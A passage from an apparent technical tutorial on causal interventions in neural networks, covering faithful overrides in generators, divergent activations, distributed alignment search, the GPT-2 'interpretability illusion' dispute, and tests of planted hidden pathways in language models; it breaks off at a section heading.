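Sharing ancestors doesn't rule out modularity in principle, but it makes exact modularity unlikely. A third of the channels in a layer may contain thousands of activations, which is probably enough to determine all 128 latent numbers. If so, each setting of the group is compatible with only one setting of the remaining channels. A hybrid combines the group with a different setting of those channels, so no noise can produce its internal state. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that a network can probably reach only some of the conceivable combinations. In practice, we therefore need to check how far a hybrid departs from what the generator can do, and whether the departure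 is visible.

### Impossible outputs in the two-pixel generator

The two-pixel generator sets V1 := 2 × Z1 and V2 := Z1 + Z2, and outputs (V1 + V2, V2). It fails the sufficient condition because V1 and V2 both depend on Z1.

For the unit (0.5, 0.2), V2 is 0.7. Overriding V1 with 2 gives the output (2.7, 0.7). The generator can produce a V1 of 2, since this happens whenever Z1 is 1. But with Z1 at 1, V2 could be 0.7 only if Z2 were −0.3, which is outside its range of 0 to 1, so no noise yields this output. When V2 is 0.7, the generator can produce any value of V1 from 0 to 1.4.

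Overriding V1 with 0 gives (0.7, 0.7) for the same unit, and the original generator produces that output from the noise (0, 0.7). But for the unit (0.9, 0.9), V2 is 1.8, so the overridden output is (1.8, 1.8), which would require Z1 = 0 and Z2 = 1.8. The original generator can therefore produce the overridden output for only some units, so the override as a whole is not faithful.

In a generator this small, one can calculate the share of units for which the altered output is possible:

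| Replacement for V1 | Units with a possible output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50% |
| Its maximum, 2 | 50% |
| Its average, 1 | 75% |
| Half its value | 75% |
| Its value in another random unit | 67% |
| The current value of V2 | 100% |

Hybridization does better than setting V1 to zero, but a third of the hybrids are still impossible. Only the last override is faithful. It is faithful despite the shared ancestor because it adjusts V1 based on the value of V2, and the original generator produces the same result when both latent numbers equal half of V2. This confirms that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

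The answer also depends on the range of the noise. If Z1 and Z2 had normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, Z2 = −0.3 would be an ordinary value and every override in the table would be faithful. Setting V1 to 50 would also be faithful, although the generator would practically never produce such an output without an override. With unbounded noise, it is more useful to ask how probable the required noise is than whether it exists.

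For a real generator, the researcher can use the inversion methods described earlier to search for noise that reproduces the altered image. If she finds it, the generator can produce that image. If the search fails, the image may be impossible or the search may have got stuck. To tell how often the search gets stuck, she can run it on ordinary outputs, which the generator can certainly produce, and compare the errors. Even success on a hundred images doesn't prove that the override is faithful, because the definition covers every unit.

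### What a distance between sets of images can show

Besserve and colleagues did not test their hybrids this way. For the faces from BEGAN, they compared whole sets of images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the measure from GAN Dissection. They used 10,000 images in each set and divided all distances by the distance between ordinary generated images and real photographs, which is therefore 1:

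| Images | Distance to generated images | Distance to real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, no override | 0 | 1 |
| Hybrids, first group | 0.036 | 1.022 |
| Hybrids, second group | 0.093 | 1.143 |
| Hybrids, third group | 0.097 | 1.158 |

The hybrids are much closer to ordinary generated images than the ordinary images are to photographs. They are also slightly further from photographs than the ordinary images, by 2 to 16 per cent. This supports the conclusion that hybridization lowers image quality only mildly. The ratios depend on the generator, though, because a poor generator's images are far from photographs, which makes any other distance look small. It would also help to know the distance between two separate sets of 10,000 ordinary images. That distance is not exactly zero, and it would show how much of the 0.036 is sampling error.

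The FID can't validate any single image, because it compares only the means and covariances of a classifier's internal features across two sets of images. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the ordinary images and 1 in the other half, while in the hybrids it is 0 in half, −√2 in a quarter and √2 in the remaining quarter. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance for this feature is zero, even though none of the hybrids has a value that occurs in an ordinary image.

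A large distance also doesn't prove that the generator couldn't have made the images without the override. If an override gave every person blond hair, every portrait might be one the generator can already make, but the set would differ a lot from the usual mix. Hybridization avoids this shift because it takes each group of channels from a random ordinary image, so the shares of hair colours and face shapes should stay roughly the same. This partly explains the low distances in the table.

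For BigGAN, Besserve and colleagues also measured how uncertain an image classifier was about individual images. They used entropy, which is zero if the classifier gives all its probability to one class and highest if it spreads the probability evenly. In the sixth block, entropy was higher for the group whose koala and teddy bear hybrids looked worse. In the fifth block, it was also high for a group that merged the shapes of a cock and an ostrich into one bird. High entropy can therefore indicate either a damaged image or an unusual but clear one, and a person has to look at the image to tell which.

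### When an impossible output is wanted

By definition, a faithful override can produce only what the original generator could. This is a drawback for anyone who wants new pictures. One aim of Besserve and colleagues is *extrapolation*, such as placing an object against a background it never appeared with in the training images, which they compare to the human ability to imagine an elephant in a china shop. An override that does this is unfaithful unless the original generator could already combine that object and background.

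They mention saturation as the other way an output can leave the original range. A very large value in one channel can push later activations to their limits and leave artefacts in the picture. The definition of faithfulness doesn't distinguish a clean picture of a teddy bear in a tree from a smear of colours, since the original model may be unable to produce either. A researcher who wants the model to extrapolate needs another test of quality.

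She also has to say whether she means BigGAN with the class label fixed at "koala" or BigGAN with any label. BigGAN might be able to produce a teddy bear in a tree with the label "teddy bear" but not with "koala". The hybrid would then be possible for BigGAN as a whole, but not for the generator she overrode.

Besserve and colleagues used the koala and teddy bear hybrids to test whether image classifiers depend on the background. Photographs in ImageNet mostly show koalas in trees. If a classifier has learned to associate trees with koalas, it may label a teddy bear in a tree as a koala. They published the answers of four pretrained classifiers for three hybrids, each of which they describe as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings:

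| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | Koala | Koala | Koala |
| Inception V3 | Koala | Koala | Teddy bear |
| NASNet large | Koala | Teddy bear | Teddy bear |
| Inception ResNet V2 | Koala | Teddy bear | Koala |

They conclude that NASNet is less affected by the change of surroundings than the other classifiers, but three images are too few to rank classifiers. In a larger test, they overrode different blocks and measured how often each classifier recognised koala or teddy bear, whichever of these two original classes it recognised better. Recognition tended to be higher when the overridden block was closer to the output, where an override changes fewer pixels. Inception ResNet V2 did better than the other classifiers for blocks 5 and 6.

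The larger test counts either animal as a success, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier ignored the background. This makes its disagreement with the other test less surprising. Both tests also have a problem because they use impossible images. If a hybrid has a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, there may be no correct answer, and a classifier can fail because of an artefact rather than the setting. The researcher could separate these causes by first asking people to label the hybrids and keeping only those they agree on.

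### Why a normal output does not prove a normal state

Even if an altered output is possible, the internal state behind it may not be. Suppose the two-pixel generator capped every pixel at 1.5. The unit (0.5, 0.2) would then produce (1.5, 0.7). Overriding V1 with 2 would give the same picture, because the first pixel was already at the limit. The output is possible, but no noise produces V1 = 2 together with V2 = 0.7.

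Checking whether the original model could have produced the output is almost useless for language models. When Gumbel-max sampling doesn't restrict the tokens, every token has a positive probability at every position, so the original model can produce any text. Every override is therefore faithful in the strict sense, even one that makes the model write gibberish. To tell whether an override takes the model outside its usual operation, we have to check its activations.

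In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues at Stanford University study how often patching creates activations that the model never produces by itself. They start with a layer of two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius r. A patch takes the first activation from one run and the second from another. If, measured from the disc's centre, the first run is at the right edge, (r, 0), and the second is at the top edge, (0, r), the patched state is at (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = √2 × r, or about 1.41 times the radius, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

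Each value in the patched state is natural, but their combination is not. If both runs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the disc, about 9 per cent of patched states lie outside it.

Grant and colleagues extend the argument to any number of activations. They prove that patching always stays within the set of natural states only if that set includes every combination of the values that single activations can take. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state with the right first value and patching in the other values one at a time, each from a natural state that has it. If no patch ever leaves the set of natural states, the resulting combination must also be in the set.

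This is the same requirement as modularity, applied to each activation. If the set also has no gaps or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The possible states of the two-pixel generator form a slanted parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2), so a third of its hybrids fall outside it.

### Measured divergence in language models

To find out whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

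- Mean-difference patching adds the same vector to every activation, namely the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction of it.
- Boundless distributed alignment search (Boundless DAS) learns which directions to patch, by training on the answers that a successful patch should produce.

They compared the altered activations with natural ones using *earth mover's distance*, the average distance that the points in one set have to move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural activations. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations exceeded this baseline. Other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation, also showed a difference.

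The sparse autoencoder result is another reason to edit the original activation instead of using the reconstruction. With the other two methods, divergence occurs even though the patches often have the intended effect on the model's answers. Grant and colleagues stress that the measurements show only that divergence is common, not that earlier conclusions are wrong.

### Divergence that later layers ignore

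An unnatural activation does no harm if the rest of the network gives the same result with or without the unnatural part. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Changing them from (3, 1) to (4, 0) leaves the sum at 4, so nothing after that layer changes, even if (4, 0) never occurs naturally. More generally, a change v does not affect the output of a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh for every activation vector h. The set of such changes is called the null space of W.

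The same can happen with a nonlinear layer. Suppose activation a is either low or high, b is 1 when a is low and 5 when a is high, and later layers use only the sign of b. Patching b from a run where a is low into one where a is high creates a state with a high a and b = 1, which never occurs naturally. The output doesn't change, because b is still positive.

Whether such a divergence matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the example with the sum, she can still draw conclusions about the layer's output, but not about how much each activation contributes to the sum, because the patch changed the contributions from 3 and 1 to 4 and 0.

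Grant and colleagues propose a way to test for harmless divergence. It works as follows:

1. Find the natural activations nearest to the altered one.
2. Fit a flat surface through these neighbours and project the altered activation onto it.
3. Subtract the projection from the altered activation. The remainder is the part that natural variation near this point does not account for.
4. Add the remainder to many natural activations and measure how much the model's output changes.

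If the largest change is below a chosen tolerance, the test classifies the divergence as harmless. That classification is only as reliable as the set of inputs tested. In one of the small networks Grant and colleagues invented, an override changes the answer from B to A as long as a separate context signal is below 0.75. If the signal is higher, the answer becomes C. Without the override, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. A researcher who tested only contexts with a signal below 0.75 would never see C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change and note that no one can test every context.

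### Training an override to stay near natural states

For methods that learn where to patch, such as DAS, Grant and colleagues suggest including the divergence in the training objective. Ordinary DAS trains only for the right answer. The added term, the *counterfactual latent loss*, also rewards patched activations for being close to a target. The target is the average of natural activations from inputs that already have the properties the patch is meant to create. If a patch should make the model treat a number as large and even, the researcher averages activations over inputs in which the number is large and even. Training adjusts only the directions for the patch, not the model's weights.

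In the Boundless DAS experiment, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the patches. A second experiment used an artificial data set with ten classes, where each activation vector contained two meaningful features and 16 numbers that were just noise. Grant and colleagues trained the patch using only a version of the new term. The distance along the two features was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy was above 99 per cent with both methods.

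They also trained patches on some classes and tested them on others with a different spacing. The new term improved accuracy on the unfamiliar classes. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural activations during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in this accuracy, and patches that stayed closer tended to work better.

The method requires the researcher to know which properties each input has, so it doesn't suit groups of channels that nobody has named. It reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the harmful part is gone. The target can itself be unnatural, since an average may be a value that never occurs. The gains on new classes come from artificial data with only two meaningful features.

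### Comparing the size of an override with natural variation

A simpler check compares how far an override moves an activation with how much activations usually differ. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this for Google's language model Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model trivia questions and had it rate its confidence in each answer, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Their experiments suggest that the model computes its confidence just after finishing the answer and stores it at the line break that follows.

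One experiment added a vector to the activation at this line break to raise or lower the confidence. The vector was the difference between the average activations for confident and unconfident answers, scaled to 3 per cent of the activation's length and then multiplied by a strength of 2 or 5. Another experiment replaced the activation with an average over many questions.

They describe each change by two numbers. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between the activation before and after the override, and is 1 if the direction stays the same. The *norm ratio* is the length of the new vector divided by the length of the old one. Changing (3, 4) to (4, 3), for example, gives a cosine similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96 and a norm ratio of 1. To find the natural variation, they compared pairs of activations from 3,000 ordinary runs. The table shows the results for layer 25, where the overrides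 had roughly their greatest effect:

| | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| More confidence, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Less confidence, strength 2 | 0.999 | 1.04 |
| More confidence, strength 5 | 0.992 | 0.91 |
| Less confidence, strength 5 | 0.994 | 1.10 |
| Average over many questions | 0.999 | 0.995 |

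Kumaran and colleagues write that all these changes are well within the natural range. Their numbers support this for strength 2 and for the average, but not for strength 5. The similarity of 0.992 at strength 5 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, while 95 per cent of natural pairs differ by less than about 4 degrees. Their main finding doesn't depend on strength 5, since they also report effects at strength 1.

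The example shows why the comparison with natural variation is necessary. Activations at this position are nearly parallel for all questions, so only a few degrees separate one question from another. Without the first row of the table, a researcher could easily mistake 0.992 for a negligible change.

In a third experiment, Kumaran and colleagues lowered the model's confidence by disrupting its access to its answer, then restored the original activation at a single position. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence. Restoring it at the next token, a useful control, changed the activation by a similar amount but recovered nothing (−1.4 per cent). The size of the change alone is therefore unlikely to explain the recovery. But the result doesn't show that the patched state was natural. Although the restored activation comes from an ordinary run, the model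 doesn't normally combine it with disrupted access to its answer.

Cosine similarity and norm ratio can miss this kind of mismatch because they measure the size of a change, regardless of whether its direction is natural. In the two-pixel generator, raising V1 from 1.0 to 1.5 for the unit (0.5, 0.2) gives a state the generator can't produce, because V1 can't exceed 1.4 when V2 is 0.7. Yet the change is small compared with the differences in V1 between units, which can be as large as 2.

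*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an activation is from the natural average, giving more weight to directions in which natural activations vary little. The software library described in *reward-lens* (2026) calculates it for every patched activation and flags those with a distance above 2. In the two-pixel generator, this threshold correctly flags the impossible state (2, 0.7), which has a distance of 3.3, and passes the possible state (0, 0.7), which has a distance of 1.9. But it also flags the possible state (0, 0), which has a distance of 2.4, and misses the impossible state (1.45, 0.7), which has a distance just under 2.

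The threshold also has to rise with the length of the activation vector. A typical natural vector of 1,000 activations has a Mahalanobis distance of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a limit of 2 would flag almost every one. It is safer to calculate the distances of natural vectors that were not used to estimate the average and spread, and to flag only overrides whose distance exceeds nearly all of theirs. Even then, a small distance does not prove that the model reached its answer in the usual way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found in tests that patches that worked through a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than patches that did not use one.

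## Deciding what the result shows about the model's mechanism

Suppose a researcher sets a group of channels to zero, replays the noise behind a portrait, and finds that the person's dark hair has turned blond. She could draw several conclusions from this, and each one in the table needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Claim | What it additionally requires |
|---|---|
| With this noise, the overridden model draws blond hair | The exact noise, sampling rule and override |
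| These channels can affect the hair in this picture | An original run that repeats exactly, for comparison |
| The unmodified model uses these channels to set hair colour | Evidence that the override worked through computations that ordinary runs also use |
| The same is true of other pictures | Results for many randomly drawn units |
| Hair colour in real people has the same causes | Knowledge about people that the training images don't contain |

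The claim in the top row is a fact about a program and is exact if the replay is exact. If the researcher had to recover the noise, the claim also depends on how accurately she recovered it and, for a language model, on the sampling rule. The second claim, that the channels can make a difference, follows from comparing the two runs. The comparison doesn't show that they normally do. For example, channels that usually control the lighting might turn hair blond only when forced to an unusual value.

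### When an override changes nothing

If overriding a variable changes the output, the variable can affect it, but a variable may still be important even if overriding it changes nothing. Let V1 and V2 be internal variables that are either 0 or 1, and let the output be Y := max(V1, V2). In a unit where both are 1, setting only one of them to 0 leaves Y at 1 because the other is still 1. A researcher who overrides one variable at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though V1 and V2 together determine Y.

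Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that such cases are rare in daily life but likely in neural networks, where many neurons in a layer do similar things. As evidence of redundancy, he notes that engineers can remove parts of a trained model without losing much performance.

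Mueller also concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. If Y were V1 + V2, setting V1 to 0 would lower Y from 2 to 1. In an intermediate case, where Y is V1 + V2 capped at 1.5, the same override would lower Y by only 0.5, although V1 would contribute 1 on its own.

One remedy is to switch variables on as well as off. If Y := max(V1, V2) and both variables are 0 in a unit, setting V1 to 1 raises Y to 1 and reveals the connection. Mueller recommends using both kinds of override and a varied set of inputs. Another remedy is to override several variables together, but a large layer has too many combinations to test them all. As a compromise, he suggests a greedy search, which builds a group by adding the most effective variable at each step. The search would not help much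 when V1 and V2 are both 1, because neither variable has an effect on its own and the search has no basis for its first choice.

A researcher who looks only at the final output can also miss a cause. Mueller borrows the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but the boulder did not save him. Similarly, one internal variable can affect a second, which affects the output, even if the first has no overall effect on it.

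Mueller found a practical case in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had looked for the features that help it continue a numbered list with "4" after 1, 2 and 3. They kept only features that affected the final prediction, and found one for continuing sequences that seemed to have no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the outcome and found earlier features for particular numbers, for sequences of numbers, and for increasing sequences. An explanation of how the model recognises a sequence must include these features, even if overriding one of them hardly changes the next word.

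### Later layers that compensate

An override can also leave the output unchanged because a later part of the network compensates for it. Suppose V1 is 1 and a backup variable B is computed by the rule B := 1 − V1, so B is 0. The output Y := V1 + B is then 1. Setting V1 to 0 raises B to 1, and Y stays at 1. Setting only B to 0 also changes nothing, since B is already 0.

Here the second cause is inactive in the original run and the override activates it, unlike in the example with the maximum. Mueller mentions two reported cases in language models: backup attention heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job, and the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for a disabled layer.

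The researcher can expose V1's contribution by setting V1 to 0 while holding B at its original value of 0, which makes Y fall to 0. If she doesn't know which variable compensates, she can hold all later activations at their original values except along the one path she wants to study. Both results are correct, since the ordinary counterfactual gives V1's total effect on the output, which is zero, and the run with B held fixed gives its direct effect, which is −1.

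Compensation is often partial. If B rose only to 0.7, the ordinary override would lower Y by 0.3 and understate V1's original contribution. The unmodified model may also use B in other units, where V1 is 0 without any override, so a backup isn't necessarily a hidden pathway.

### Distributed alignment search

To make a claim about the natural mechanism, a researcher first needs to say what she thinks it is. She can write her hypothesis as a small causal model with named variables, then check whether overriding part of the network has the same effect as overriding the matching variable in the small model. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) automates the search for the matching part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the idea with a network that decides whether two inputs are both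 1:

- H1 := 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- H2 := 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2
- The answer is "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8.

For the inputs (1, 1), the sum of H1 and H2 is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network answers "true". It answers "false" for every other pair of inputs. One hypothesis is that H1 stores the first input and H2 the second. To test it, we run the network on (0, 1) and replace H1 with its value from the run on (1, 1). If the hypothesis were right, the network would answer "true". But H1 becomes 0.60 and H2 stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false".

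The hypothesis fails only because it is stated in terms of single activations. H1 and H2 are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly. If we change the first coordinate from 0 to 1 and rotate forward again, we get H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, and the network outputs "true". The network does store the two inputs separately, but each one is spread over both activations.

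In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS finds one by gradient descent:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
2. Rotate the activations of the chosen layer in both runs.
3. Replace some of the base run's coordinates with those from the source run, rotate back, and compute the rest of the network.
4. Compare the answer with the one the small model gives after the corresponding override, and adjust the rotation to make them agree more often.

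Researchers usually report the result as *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such replacements after which the network and the small model agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible overrides have the same effect in both models. In practice, researchers test only a sample of them.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent on two tasks. In one, a network received two pairs of items and decided whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found directions for the two intermediate comparisons. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed in a single word. DAS found what looked like a variable for the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", but closer inspection showed that it consisted of separate representations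 of the two words. The model might therefore compute the relation only in a later layer, a possibility the perfect score did not reveal.

### A hidden pathway in three activations

A search for an override that produces the right answer can also find one that bypasses the natural mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three activations, h1 := x, h2 := 0 and h3 := x, and outputs 2 × h2 + h3.

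In ordinary runs, h3 carries the input to the output. The output ignores h1, although h1 varies with the input. It would respond to h2, but h2 is always zero. Makelov and colleagues patch a direction that consists of equal parts of h1 and h2. The table shows what happens when they run the network on the input 1 and patch in values from a run on the input 5:

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
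| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h1 and h2 patched completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, mixed direction of h1 and h2 patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the sum of h1 and h2 is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, and the patch raises the sum to 5 by adding 2 to each activation. This difference comes entirely from h1, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch puts half of it into h2, which does. The patch gives exactly the right output for any pair of inputs, so DAS could choose this direction as readily as h3. But h2 is zero on every ordinary input, so the route through h2 is a hidden pathway.

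Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that the next layer ignores and patch only the rest. The second is to patch the whole component that contains the direction. If that has no effect, as in the fourth row of the table, a large effect from patching the direction alone is suspicious.

### The dispute over GPT-2

They applied these checks to GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". This requires information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work on this task had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward layer in layer 8.

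Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names, first in this feed-forward layer and then in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A loss of more than 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average. They also counted how often a patch switched the model's answer to the wrong name.

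| What they patched | Feed-forward layer: preference lost | Answers switched | Residual stream: preference lost | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part that later computations ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. Every direction there affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part ignored by the three attention heads that copy the name. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, DAS found an even more effective direction, so finding an effective direction is poor evidence of what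 the layer learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT2-XL, where a patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such patches come close to ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one layer. A ROME edit can therefore succeed in a layer that did not store the fact. Likewise, the success of other edits, such as the one that changed where the model placed the Louvre, doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

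Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They regard the directions as facts about how networks spread information over many activations. They also argue that the check with the ignored part removed would reject h3 itself, which everyone agrees is the direction the small network uses. The part of h3 that affects the output is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector, with the inputs 1 and 5 from the table, gives 1.8 instead of 5.

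That calculation depends on the length of the vector, which is only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so h3 passes. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but here rescaling removes it.) However, the mixed direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction, and h3 and the mixed direction have the same component along it. The check therefore can't distinguish them in such a small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer has 3,072 activations and the next step depends on at most 768 directions among them.

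Their other criticism is about the size of the effect. They read a 4.2 per cent switch rate as a failure to find anything, and note that a large percentage loss of preference can reflect only a small change in probability. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it has lost about half of its preference. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 usually starts from a much stronger preference, with average odds of about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7 per cent of that preference would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for one component, although it rarely switches the answer.

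The two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and obtained 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer. They disagree about whether a direction counts as part of the mechanism if its effect normally cancels out. Makelov and colleagues concede that a layer could contain two meaningful directions with opposite effects, and that rotating the three activations makes the mixed direction look as natural as h3. They consider such cancellation unlikely to be common because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts of the model that exchange information. A successful patch can't show whether ordinary runs use the route, which is what matters for a claim about the natural mechanism.

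### Planted pathways in four language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which overrides succeed through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted such pathways. In each test, they added 24 small computations to a trained model. Each outputs zero unless the value along a particular direction in a later layer exceeds the highest value reached on any of the test prompts. The model's answers to these prompts stay the same, but an override can push the value over the threshold. Repeating the override with the pathways switched off shows whether its success depended on them. If the answer changes back, the override was a *wrong-mechanism success*.

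The experiments used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model predicted "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it predicted "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". The experiments covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 overrides, including ordinary patches, added vectors and directions found by DAS.

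Liu and Chen then tested whether various measures could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

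Two of the measures are the distance from the overridden activation to the nearest natural one and its distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local PCA). Neither scored above 0.62. On the pronoun task, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so they tended to give the wrong answer. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance did better in some tests, with a maximum of 0.82, but fell to 0.28 in others.

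Their own test looks at what happens after the override. It has three steps:

1. For each neuron in the later feed-forward layers, record the range of its values in natural runs that gave the same answer.
2. Repeat the overridden run, but clamp each of these neurons to its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, and divide it by the size of a typical preference.

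For example, if an override puts the logit of "she" 3 above that of "he", and clamping puts it 1 below, clamping has reduced the preference for "she" by 4. If the typical preference on natural prompts is also 4, the score is 4/4 = 1. Clamping should reduce the preference only a little in a genuine success, because the neurons that produced it were already within their usual ranges.

The test is good at finding pathways that push individual neurons out of range. To make it harder, Liu and Chen also planted pathways that act through 128 neurons while keeping each one within its usual range, so that only the combination is unnatural. In a variant of the test, they first moved the activations of each later layer towards nearby natural combinations and then clamped them. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across models and tasks:

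| Measure | Pathways that push neurons out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour or local PCA at the override | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping each later neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after moving towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The score of 0.94 comes from GPT-2 on the verb task. On the three larger models, plain clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when all neurons stayed in range. The variant raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen2.5-7B's verb task, but was no better than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task.

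DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with pathways that push neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways, depending on the model and the type of pathway. For GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers reduced this share from nearly all successes to less than 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. When they kept the penalty but barred DAS from the directions that the model normally uses, it succeeded less often, and at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still relied mainly on planted pathways.

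### What planted pathways can show about real ones

Planted pathways let us test a detector against a known answer. A measure that misses pathways known to exist can't be used to rule them out in an ordinary model. The experiments also show that DAS will use a shortcut if one is available and effective, but not how often training produces such shortcuts. Liu and Chen set the strength of the planted pathways, which may partly explain why DAS tends to use them.

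High detection scores also need some caution because clamping finds neurons that leave their range, and three of the four kinds of pathway were designed to make neurons do that. For pathways made of normally silent neurons, clamping does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen determined the right answer. They treat these results as a sanity check and the pathways that keep neurons in range as the real test. Small differences between scores mean little, since repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed some scores by up to 0.21.

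They also applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, flagging an override if clamping removed more than one typical preference. For patches, added vectors and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successes for any model and task.

To make hidden pathways more likely, they again barred DAS from its usual direction and from the main directions of natural variation. With one main direction barred, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and clamping flagged none of these successes. In Qwen2.5-7B, clamping flagged 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of these overrides were at the last token of the prompt. The overrides pushed neurons the model normally uses beyond their natural range and did not depend on normally silent ones.

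Liu and Chen call the Qwen successes candidates because they can't switch off a pathway they did not plant. Clamping can also make a decision seem more dependent on unusual activity than it is, for instance if later layers react to the clamping itself.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that push neurons out of range. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. It detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed in range. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or through another word.

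A researcher who wants to claim that a direction belongs to the natural mechanism should therefore combine several checks. She can patch the whole component, remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and clamp the later neurons. She should also find which earlier parts of the model write to the direction in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues did this last check for their residual-stream direction and found that its values come from attention heads that earlier work had linked to the order of the names.

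### One sample and the average

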